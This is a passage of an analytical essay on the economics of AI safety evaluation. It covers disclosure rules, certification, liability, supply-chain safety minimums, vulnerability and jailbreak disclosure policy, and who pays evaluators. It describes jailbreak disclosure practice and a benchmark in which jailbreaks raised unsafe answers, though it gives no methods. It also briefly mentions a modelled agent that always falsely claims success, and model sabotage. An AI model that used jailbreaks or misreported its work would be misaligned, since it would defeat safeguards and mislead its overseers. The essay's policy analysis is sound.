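If buyers can't see *s*, they pay the same price whatever its value, so the developer provides no safety and welfare is zero. If an evaluator publishes the exact value of *s*, buyers will pay 60*s* more for the model. The developer's gain is 60*s* − 100*s*², which is highest at *s* = 0.3, and welfare is 30 − 9 = 21. The developer stops short of 0.5 because nobody pays it to protect outsiders.

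Now suppose the evaluator certifies only whether *s* has reached 0.5. Buyers assume that a model without the certificate has no safety, so the certificate adds 30 to the price. Reaching 0.5 costs 25, so the developer complies, and welfare is 25, the highest possible. The developer keeps 5 after that cost, compared with 9 under exact disclosure. It would prefer to stop at 0.3, but without a certificate a model at 0.3 sells for no more than one at zero. The model is therefore safer than under exact disclosure, even though buyers have less information.

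This advantage can disappear when developers differ. Suppose there is also a high-cost developer that has to spend 200*s*² on safety. Under exact disclosure it chooses a safety level of 0.15, and the welfare from its model is 15 − 4.5 = 10.5. The certificate would cost it 50 and bring in 30, so it provides no safety. Total welfare is then 31.5 under exact disclosure and 25 under the certificate.

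The evaluator could lower the pass mark to 0.3, the highest level at which the high-cost developer breaks even. Both developers would then comply, and total welfare would be 33. Using two grades would raise welfare further. With marks at 0.2 and 0.4, the low-cost developer earns 8 from either grade, so a small extra incentive would lead it to choose the higher one, while the high-cost developer would choose the lower one.

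| What the evaluator publishes | Low-cost developer's *s* | High-cost developer's *s* | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact score | 0.3 | 0.15 | 31.5 |
| Certificate at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Certificate at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 33 |
| Grades at 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 36 |
| Best possible outcome | 0.5 | 0.25 | 37.5 |

Badly spaced grades lose this gain. If the marks were 0.3 and 0.5, the low-cost developer would choose the lower grade, which earns it 9 instead of 5, and total welfare would fall back to 33. To place the marks well, an evaluator has to know each developer's safety costs, which are much harder to find out than how safe a model is. An exact score doesn't require this knowledge, so it is the less risky choice for an evaluator that knows little about the industry.

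A certificate can beat an exact score here only because outsiders bear some of the harm. If the law made buyers pay for outsiders' losses too, buyers would value safety at 100*s*, and exact disclosure would lead the two developers to 0.5 and 0.25, the best possible outcome. If buyers bore none of the harm, neither a score nor a certificate would change the price, and both developers would provide no safety. Between these extremes, with costs of this shape, the strictest certificate a developer will accept requires twice the safety it would choose under an exact score. For a hazard such as the ability to hack strangers' networks, buyers bear very little of the harm, so even twice that level of safety would be low. A certificate for that hazard would achieve much more if a regulator, court or insurer attached a penalty to failing it.

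The example also assumes that the certifier is honest, which depends partly on who pays it, and that *s* captures every hazard. If the certificate covers only some hazards, developers have the same reason to neglect the others as they do with any incomplete published score.

### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

The developer in that example knew how safe its model was. In practice, a developer often has to run a test to find out, and a requirement to publish the results gives it a reason not to test. The economic literature is divided on whether this makes mandatory disclosure self-defeating, though the usual conclusion is that it does.

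*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) analyses people who can investigate the value of something before they trade it. When disclosure was voluntary, they had a socially excessive incentive to investigate. Requiring sellers to disclose was desirable, but buyers might need to be allowed to keep quiet. In this model, a duty to disclose does reduce sellers' testing, but from a level that was too high.

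Voluntary disclosure can lead to too much testing. Suppose a model is worth 50 to a deployer before accident losses, which are equally likely to be 0 or 80, so an untested model is worth 10. A test costs 18 and lets the deployer avoid a risky model, which raises the expected value to 25. The gain of 15 is less than the cost, so the test is wasteful. Under mandatory disclosure, the developer doesn't test. Under voluntary disclosure, if deployers expect no tests, a developer that tests can sell for 50 after a good result, or hide a bad result and still sell for 10. That is worth 30 on average, or 12 after the cost of the test, which is more than the 10 it would get without testing. So developers test, deployers learn to distrust silence, and welfare falls from 10 to 7.

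In that example the developer collects the whole value of the test through its price. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied companies that cannot do so because they charge the same price to customers who value the product differently. If demand is a straight line, a company under mandatory disclosure gains half of what society could gain from a test. Let *K* be the most that any customer would pay for a harmless product, *c* the cost of making one, *h* the expected harm and *m* the slope of demand. Maximum welfare is (*K* − *c* − *h*)²/2*m*, and the company's profit at its most profitable price is (*K* − *c* − *h*)²/4*m*. Since profit is half of welfare at every level of harm, the company also gets half of the benefit of learning *h*. A company that has to publish will therefore skip any test that costs more than half of the test's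 value to society. Letting companies hide bad results makes testing more attractive to them and can partly correct this.

Which effect is larger depends on the cost of the test. Suppose again that a model's accident losses are equally likely to be 0 or 80 for each deployer. Each developer must charge the same price to its three potential customers, one who values the model at 60 before losses and two who value it at 30. Only half of the developers can run a test, because no adequate test exists for the others' models, and deployers can't tell the two groups apart.

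If a developer proves its model safe, the developer sells it to all three customers at 30 each, earning 90 and creating 120 of value. Nobody buys a model known to be risky. An untested model has an expected loss of 40, so only the customer who values it most buys it, for 20.

Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tests earns either 90 or nothing, an average of 45. It earns 20 if it doesn't test, so it tests only if the cost is below 25. Under voluntary disclosure, it can stay silent about a bad result and pass as untested. Deployers know this and pay a silent developer only 6.67, and developers test if the cost is below 35. The table shows average welfare per developer, including the cost of testing.

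| Rule | Test costs 20 | Test costs 26 | Test costs 34 | Test costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 25 | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Mandatory disclosure of known risks | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Duty to test, where a test exists, and disclose | 30 | 27 | 23 | 15 |

When a test costs 20, developers test under every rule, and mandatory disclosure is better because nobody unknowingly buys a risky model. At 26, developers stop testing under mandatory disclosure but continue under voluntary disclosure, which is better because some models turn out to be safe and reach more customers. At 34, developers still test under voluntary disclosure, but they hide bad results, so the tests are no longer worth their cost. A duty to test does well until the cost exceeds 40, the value of a fully disclosed test. At 50, it forces developers to run tests that cost more than they are worth.

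Polinsky and Shavell prove that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. They note that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should require disclosure. Governments can't, because they don't know what each test costs or what is worth testing. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for the toxicity of the smoke. A duty to test AI models would have similar gaps, especially for hazards that nobody has thought of.

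Which rule is better also depends on what the developer already knows. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure gives the best outcome if seller and buyer know equally little before the seller investigates. If the seller already knows more, mandatory disclosure is no longer best, and voluntary disclosure does better under certain conditions. AI developers usually know more than deployers because they have watched the model during training. Deployers could therefore suspect that a developer who skipped a test feared the result, and a developer with good reason to expect a clean result might run an unnecessary test to remove that suspicion. Polinsky and Shavell considered such prior knowledge and concluded that either rule could still be better.

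Their theory omits a developer's ability to fix what it finds, which matters a great deal for AI. In their model the product's harm is fixed, so a hidden bad result is useful only to the seller. A developer that privately discovers that its agent deletes files can retrain it, which strengthens the case for letting developers test in private. But a developer has much less reason to fix a hazard that threatens only outsiders. The benefits of voluntary disclosure in their model also come entirely from customers learning about good results, while for the most dangerous hazards the public mainly needs to know about the bad ones.

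### What liability changes

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company under a negligence rule pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Companies take just enough care to avoid paying, so customers still bear the losses and the comparison between voluntary and mandatory disclosure stays the same. The analysis concerns care in making the product. If a court also treated a company's own test results as proof that it had known of a defect, developers would have another reason not to test.

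Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers can then ignore the risk, and it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. In the example with three customers, a developer with an untested model would sell it to the keenest customer for 60, expect to pay 40 in compensation and keep 20. A developer that knew its model was safe would earn 90, and one that knew its model was risky would not sell it, because it would owe 80 on a sale of 60. These are the same profits as under mandatory disclosure, so a developer again tests only if the cost is below 25. Strict liability therefore keeps models that are known to be risky off the market even if nobody publishes a report, but it leads to too little testing, because a developer would not run a test that costs 26 even though it would be worth 40 to society.

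Liability can make a company want to disclose its product's risks. If customers can reduce the harm by being careful, and the law denies compensation to those who aren't, a strictly liable company gains from telling them what precautions to take. For instance, a developer that had to pay for files its agent deleted would want to warn every deployer to keep backups.

These conclusions hold only if the developer pays in full for the harm it causes. For many AI harms it won't, because victims can't trace the damage to a particular model or because the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Polinsky and Shavell also consider only harm to customers. People who never bought the system may need information to protect themselves, even when they can sue afterwards. Owners of weakly defended networks, for example, would rather patch them before an attack than seek compensation.

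### When an outsider runs the test

An independent evaluator changes the incentive to test only if the developer can't prevent the test. A developer that commissions an audit faces the same choice as one that tests its own model. If the law made developers publish every audit they commissioned, they would commission fewer. Some of the New York employers who paid for audits and then withheld them would probably not have ordered them if they had been required to publish them.

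If an evaluator can test a model without the developer's permission, a developer that fears bad news can't prevent the test. In the example with three customers, an evaluator that tested every testable model and published the results would produce the same welfare as a duty to test and disclose, provided its costs were the same. Its costs could well be lower, because it can use one test on many models. Suppose that, of the total cost of 26, designing the test costs 20 and running it costs 6. An evaluator that used the test on ten models would spend 8 on each, and average welfare would rise from 27 to 36. Unlike a regulator, an evaluator also knows what its own tests cost and can skip those that aren't worthwhile, though it still has to judge how much a result would be worth to deployers and the public.

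Outsiders also help with tests that developers run themselves. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a reputable independent body could vouch for a company's published results so that customers would believe them. But they assume that no outsider can certify that a company has *not* tested, because a private auditor can't discover what a company knows. The state can find out more because it can demand documents and take testimony under oath. Polinsky and Shavell's assumption may not hold for an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with some of the access its staff have and so might see which tests it has run.

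If developers could certify that they hadn't tested, deployers could distinguish them from developers that were hiding something. Silence would again be a bad sign, and voluntary disclosure would produce the same results as mandatory disclosure. In the example, society would be better off if a test costs 20 but worse off if it costs 26, because at 26 developers would stop testing.

### When a developer and a deployer share the work

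The safety of an AI product usually depends on work by both the developer and the deployer. The deployer may add filters and test the model for its own purpose. Two recent theoretical papers analyze what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety here, and they reach different conclusions about whether a weak minimum can make products less safe.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a developer and one or more deployers. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, the companies agree how to share the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the deployers then add more. In the simplest version, customers pay an amount equal to the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

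If the companies split the revenue evenly, each adds 0.25 to safety, final safety is 0.5, and each keeps a profit of 0.1875. The deployer adds 0.25 however safe the product already is, so if the developer did nothing, safety would reach only 0.25 and the developer would earn 0.125. The developer invests to avoid that loss of revenue.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to bring the product, which is already at 0.5, to at least 0.4. The developer can stop investing, because the law will make the deployer reach 0.4 alone. The developer then spends nothing and receives half of the revenue, 0.2, which is more than it earned before. The deployer spends 0.16 and keeps 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. Safety therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way.

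Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety minimum for the deployer lowers safety whenever the developer and deployer both get a share of the revenue. This also happens if they renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the minimum. In an example with renegotiation, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The range of minimums that backfire is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. A minimum at or above the safety level reached without regulation can't backfire.

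Minimums for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, each spends 0.25, receives 0.5 and keeps 0.25. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than without regulation. Promises to invest more wouldn't achieve this, because the deployer moves last and would do better by adding only its usual 0.25. The law lets each company rely on the other to invest, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, although they could have other motives, such as burdening smaller rivals.

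Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more reassuring result. The paper assumes that one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing deployers. The developer invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers add their own safety work and then compete for customers. Only deployers bear the losses from accidents, through fines and damaged reputations, and accidents become rarer as the developer or a deployer collects more data for safety training. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic language or bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

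Each deployer in this model has a target, the point at which another unit of safety data would cost more than it saves in accidents. The deployer adds whatever the developer's work leaves short of that target, so if the target is 10 and the developer's work counts for 6, the deployer adds 4. A legal minimum of 8 changes nothing because the total is already 10. A minimum of 12 raises safety to 12, and Tsoy proves that the developer invests at least as much as before. A minimum for the developer can't lower the total either. But strict minimums reduce profits, so deployers may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market.

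The developer invests in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents, because a safer model saves the deployers money and the developer can recover part of that saving through its fees. Since it recovers only part, it may invest too little. The deployers might all gain by paying it to invest more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit. The deployers tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each one's gain from lower costs is business taken from rivals.

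In the paper's extensions, moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on. New liability for the developer makes safety more valuable but reduces the profits that pay for safety work. Even counting harm to consumers doesn't always justify more safety spending. Safer AI is cheaper to use, so companies use more of it, and if some accidents are unavoidable, the extra use can cause more harm than the extra safety prevents.

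### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to the earlier paper's simplified costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Laufer and colleagues do model bargaining over revenue, and regulation backfired in their simulations under all three standard bargaining rules they tried. The more important difference seems to be how the deployer reacts when the developer does less to make the product safe. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds the same amount of safety as before, so the developer's cuts make the product less safe until a legal minimum forces the deployer to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, the deployer makes up the difference anyway, so a weak minimum gives the developer no new opportunity to cut.

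Neither paper tests its assumption against what companies do. A study of how much safety work deployers do on safer and less safe versions of the same model would help decide between the two assumptions. A deployer can do just enough work to reach a safety target only if it knows how safe the model already is, and some of the AI vendors studied by Kuehnert and colleagues didn't know how the developer of their underlying model had trained it. Such a vendor may do the same safety work on every model, which is closer to what Laufer and colleagues assume.

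Published evaluations matter for a similar reason. In Tsoy's analysis, the developer invests because deployers can see the result and will pay more for it. If they couldn't see it, they would pay the same fee whatever the developer did, so the developer would have no reason to invest. Tsoy's optimistic conclusions therefore depend on deployers having reliable information about the AI model, which an independent evaluator could provide.

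### An audit that measures the wrong harm

Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, asks instead whether users will choose a safer AI agent and whether they will be better off if they do. The players are the users in a community and two agents. One agent seeks approval and always claims to have fulfilled the request. The other scores its possible responses for the harm they would do through greed, ego, aggression and deceit, and picks the least harmful, which may mean refusing. This second agent audits itself, so the model applies to independent evaluators only by analogy. The model also doesn't include bargaining between developers and deployers.

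The key assumption is that users eventually notice when an agent has failed them and tell each other. The community's memory of harm only grows, while its shared resources run down. Under certain conditions on how readily users heed other people's experience, there is a tipping point in the share of users with the self-auditing agent. Above it, the remaining users almost certainly switch to that agent too, and below it, the community drifts back to the flattering agent. If the tipping point is 40%, the community needs more than ten independent voices for the self-auditing agent to have the advantage. The community also can't be too large, because a few early adopters would then be unlikely to reach the tipping point before the resources ran out.

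The self-auditing agent can win the market without doing good. Suppose it reduces harm from deceit by 2 per request compared with its rival, but increases harm from greed by 5. An audit that counts only deceit would record an improvement of 2, while a community that cares equally about both harms would be worse off by 3. The agent would keep passing its own audit, and once everyone used it, there would be no other agent to compare it with. Lewis-Sandy finds nothing in the model that would correct the mistake. Even an audit with the right priorities can lock in harm that appears only after the agent has taken over the market.

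The most worrying version of this result, in which an agent with a badly weighted audit wins the market, requires that agent to be much more useful to each user than its rival, by about 80% of the maximum amount by which the flattering agent can overstate its benefits. That condition is questionable because the model's premise is that an agent which deliberates and sometimes refuses is no more useful to the individual than one that grants every request. If that premise holds, the badly audited agent fails to attract users. The risk is greater for a certificate attached to a product that people want anyway, such as a popular chatbot with a safety seal that doesn't cover some of its harms.

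### Which conclusions hold across the models

| Model | Who decides | Assumption that matters most | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | A regulator, a developer and one or more deployers | A deployer adds a fixed amount of safety to what it receives | A weak minimum for deployers alone lowers safety, and minimums for both companies can raise it |
| Tsoy | A developer and several competing deployers | Each deployer tops safety up to its own target | Minimums never lower safety, but strict ones can drive companies out |
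| Lewis-Sandy | Users choosing between two agents | Users learn from each other's experience | The self-auditing agent can win the market and still do harm |

The most robust conclusion is that a company does too little safety work or testing when it collects only part of the benefit. This holds in the certificate example, in Polinsky and Shavell's case of straight-line demand, and for the developer in both supply-chain models. Competing deployers in Tsoy's model are an exception. They tend to invest more than is best for the industry's profit and, where competition is fierce enough, more than is best for companies and consumers combined, leaving aside the harm that accidents do to consumers. Stricter requirements also raise safety throughout, until they become so expensive that a company gives up, as the high-cost developer does in the certificate example and companies can in both supply-chain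 models.

Both supply-chain models also imply that a minimum for the developer alone doesn't lower the final product's safety as long as both companies stay in the market. Weak minimums can backfire when they fall mainly on the deployer, but only if deployers don't already compensate for a developer's cuts. Adding a token minimum for the developer doesn't remove this danger. With the even split of revenue used above, minimums of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the deployer would still lower safety from 0.5 to 0.45. A legislator unsure which model is right could avoid the danger by also requiring the developer to do at least as much safety work as it would have done without regulation.

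Other conclusions depend more on specific assumptions. Voluntary disclosure is better than mandatory disclosure only when developers can't collect the full value of a test and the test's cost falls within a certain range. A certificate is better than an exact score only when outsiders bear some of the harm and the evaluator sets the passing standard at a level developers can afford to meet. Evidence on testing costs, and on how much safety costs different developers, would therefore be more useful for choosing a rule than another general proof that either rule can be better.

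Most of these published models leave out losses to outsiders. Polinsky and Shavell count only customers' losses, and Tsoy adds uncompensated harm to consumers but excludes catastrophes. Lewis-Sandy counts the harm that one user's request does to the rest of the community, but studies an agent that audits itself, not the effect of published evaluations. The certificate example includes outsiders, and it suggests that publication aimed at buyers, in any form, will do little about a hazard that barely affects them. For such a hazard, lawmakers would have to make someone pay for the harm or set a minimum safety level. Publication could still help potential victims protect themselves, but it could also help attackers.

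## When should a dangerous finding be made public, and how much of it?

Publishing a dangerous finding warns deployers and possible victims and presses the developer to act, but it can also show attackers what to try. That risk is greatest when the finding is a method, such as a jailbreak, which gets a model to give answers that its safeguards normally block. Attackers learn little from a published hacking score except which model would be most useful to them, and they gain nothing from a report that a chatbot flatters its users.

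Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, reflects this difference. When Transluce finds a security flaw, a category that includes the most serious jailbreaks, it tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days. For behaviour such as flattery or deception, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, based partly on whether secrecy would protect anyone or only keep consumers from choosing a safer product.

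### How a deadline speeds up a fix

Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products have faced this conflict for decades. The usual compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses a coordinator that chooses the publication date and a vendor that chooses when to release a fix, and shows why the best date can lie between immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

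Suppose a vendor would normally take 100 days to fix a flaw, and finishing sooner, on day *t*, costs it an extra (100 − *t*)²/20. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who have found it themselves do 4 units of damage a day. Once it is public, attackers do 40 a day. The damage ends when the fix comes out. The vendor bears a tenth of the damage and its customers bear the rest.

| Coordinator publishes | Vendor releases the fix | Total damage plus cost of hurrying |
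|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Day 60 | 2,480 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | 1,400 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 320 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 365 |
| Never | Day 96 | 385 |

The vendor loses only 0.4 a day while the flaw is secret, so it does little to hurry the fix. The prospect of publication raises that loss to 4 a day, which makes it worthwhile to finish the fix by day 60 but no sooner. Publishing before day 60 therefore exposes customers without speeding up the fix.

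Disclosure can also do harm when a fix is ready, because the fix reveals the flaw and protects only the users who install it. Suppose 70 of 100 users install it, and attackers then hit the other 30. If the flaw had been kept secret, attackers might still have found it, with probability *p*, and hit all 100 users. Secrecy would then have led to 100*p* victims on average, so releasing the fix reduces harm only if *p* is above 30%. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) uses a fuller model and similarly concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws at low cost.

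### Shorter deadlines

AI is making that search easier. In May 2026, Linux founder Linus Torvalds complained that the project's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If several honest researchers find a flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker could probably find it too.

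Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. The company will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

In the example, if rediscovery raises the daily damage from a secret flaw from 4 to 16, a 60-day deadline reduces total damage by 317 compared with permanent secrecy, up from 65. But a 30-day deadline would still be worse than a 60-day one, with total damage of 1,760 instead of 1,040, because the vendor would still not finish the fix before day 60. A shorter deadline helps only if vendors can also fix flaws faster.

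AI can help write fixes, but volunteers maintain much open-source software and have to check each fix. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws that it had reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and it knew of fixes for 629. Some of the rest were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. Anthropic did not publish some serious reports when its old 90-day deadline passed, and in November it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Vendors that expect such extensions have less reason to fix flaws quickly.

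### Giving defenders the model first

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) consider the earlier decision of when to release a model that is good at finding flaws. In their three-player game, a developer first chooses who gets its new model and when. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a fix, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work backwards from the released fix, and build an attack.

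Each side gets one attempt a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. A step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. The table adds up the average times for one flaw, using the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as the old model and Mythos Preview as the new one. It leaves out attacks that start from the fix.

| Who has the new model | Weeks until the defender releases a fix | Weeks until the attacker is ready |
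|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Both | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| The defender only | 10.2 | 11.7 |

Giving both sides the new model speeds up both but doubles the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes first. In the full game, when the two sides raced over two flaws, the best choice for Mythos Preview was to give the defender 24 weeks of early access. This lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 when the model was released to everyone at once. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations for each of the four model releases that Landolt and colleagues studied.

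The direction of this result is more believable than the 24-week figure. The success rates are estimates from five simulated experts, all played by one OpenAI model that had read benchmark results, and the developer's loss from waiting is an assumption. The game also has only one developer. If a rival released an equally capable model in week five, the defender's advantage would end then.

Treating all defenders as one player also hides their unequal access to new models. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, but most owners of weakly defended networks had no access. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings inside the programme and relaxed the rule only in May. An evaluator's published score can reach the defenders whom such a programme leaves out. Publishing the score during early access is also fairly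 safe, because attackers can't yet use the model.

### When the flaw is in the AI model

A flaw in one AI model often affects others. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on other developers' models, probably because developers train on similar data with similar methods. A flaw in a model can also reach every product built on it. If an evaluator warns only one developer and publishes after that developer's fix, the other developers get no warning before publication.

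*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed borrowing three practices from software security: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes run by developers, and legal protection for good-faith testers. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain how this would work. A report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state how often the bad output appears, since a model may fail on one attempt and not on the next. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected developer, host and app maker, set the publication date and handle requests for more time. Developers would accept reports about safety as well as security, let people report anonymously, and keep in touch with them while working on a fix.

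By late 2026 developers had adopted little of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the companies grade reports by unpublished rules. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work by several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and he and Barton-Cooper have reported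 jailbreaks themselves, so they know the system well and have a stake in changing it.

Anthropic's channel for cyber-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is much closer to the proposal. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also invites reports of jailbreaks by email, although Longpre and Appel consider an email address inadequate. When Anthropic finds a serious flaw in other people's software, it plans to give the maintainers 30 days before publishing it, but participants in its weapons-related programme need its consent to reveal even a jailbreak it has already fixed.

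Nobody yet runs a full coordination centre for flaws in AI models. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free tool that prepares one report for many recipients (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). They estimate that filing separately with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At its release, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which also dates from July, handles software flaws found by AI, not flaws in AI models (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*).

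Deadlines also work less well for AI models than for ordinary software. A developer can't recall a model whose weights anyone may download, so a deadline won't get the copies already in use fixed. For such models, Transluce may withhold dangerous details without setting a date for publishing them. It can still warn deployers that a safeguard fails, which is most of what they need to know.

### Publishing part of the evidence

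An evaluator can often warn the public about a weakness without revealing how to exploit it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on 264 hazardous requests, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19% on average. The paper gives a grade for each model and the change in its rate of safe answers, but withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the specific jailbreaks. Authorised auditors can see this material under controlled conditions. Keeping it secret also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

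Maple and colleagues published results for each type of hazard only as averages over all eight models. An average of 10% unsafe answers could mean that every model fails a tenth of the time, or that seven never fail and one fails 80% of the time, so a deployer worried about one hazard can't tell which model to avoid. The researchers restricted the results mainly for accuracy. Each hazard had only 24 requests, and the automated grader still made too many errors for them to give proper error margins.

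They plan to publish more detail when they can measure it reliably, except on weapons of mass harm, where they expect to publish nothing more detailed than averages across all the models. Child safety experts advised them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so they expect to publish those results. They judged both hazards extremely serious, but more people could use detailed results to protect against child sexual exploitation than against weapons of mass harm.

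Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a general scheme with four levels of disclosure, which researchers can combine. The last column of the table shows what an ordinary reader can check when researchers use each level alone.

| Level | What the researchers release | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results | Nearly everything, by repeating the test |
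| Public with redactions | The same without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details | The method and the reasoning, but not whether the attack works as reported |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | Whether those outsiders confirm the result |
| Delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why it is secret, then the material itself | Almost nothing until the release |

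Researchers might withhold a result as hazardous when it is merely embarrassing. Navaie would require a committee to put in writing who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction would be enough, and when to reconsider. The members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could appeal to a new committee. However, the lead researcher would sit on the original committee and so have a say in withholding the evidence for their own claim. Navaie also recommends publishing digital fingerprints of the withheld files so that readers could later confirm that nobody had altered them.

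MLCommons combines redaction with controlled access, which makes its findings easier to check than redaction alone would, provided that outsiders use the access. So far, one of MLCommons' own member organisations has reviewed the attack code, and staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia helped to write the paper. Outside checks are rare in AI safety research. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small, and Navaie coded it alone.

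## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Readers who can't repeat a test have good reason to ask who paid for it. Economists have studied whether it matters who pays mostly in older industries, especially credit rating, where agencies grade the risk that a borrower won't repay and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Their theories suggest an evaluator can mislead the public without lying.

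### What a paid certifier sells

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri asked how much a profit-seeking monopoly certifier would choose to reveal. Suppose that the developers of the same four AI models, worth 50, 30, 25 and 20 to deployers, can't prove anything themselves. A certifier sells a stamp to any developer who pays 11.25. If deployers expect every developer to buy the stamp, they assume that a model without one is the worst and offer 20 for it, while they pay the average value, 31.25, for a stamped model. Every developer therefore buys the stamp and is left with 20. The certifier collects 45 from the four developers, and deployers learn nothing from the stamp.

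Selling exact scores would earn the certifier at most 25, all of it from the developer of the safest model. The other developers would gain too little from a score to pay much for one.

Lizzeri found that if some products are so bad that nobody should buy them, the certifier reveals only whether a product is one of them. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. The theory fits today's AI evaluators loosely, since there are several and most are nonprofits. It would fit much better if a law made one commercial firm the only source of a certificate that developers needed.

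### Shopping among honest evaluators

Competition causes a different problem when the seller can choose which result to publish. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assumed that every rater is honest but makes mistakes. Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 50, and each evaluator is independently equally likely to give it 40 or 60. A developer that hires two evaluators and publishes the better result will publish 60 three times out of four, so its average published score is 55. With four evaluators, the average is 58.75. Buyers who don't account for this selection will overestimate the model's safety, even though every evaluator reported its findings honestly.

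The bias grows as evaluators disagree more. If their errors were 2 points instead of 10, shopping between two of them would add only 1 point. Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that shopping becomes worthwhile as products become more complex, and used this to explain the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. On this theory, a developer would gain little by shopping for an evaluator to count how many hacking challenges its model solves, and much more by shopping for one to judge whether the model might sabotage the company's work.

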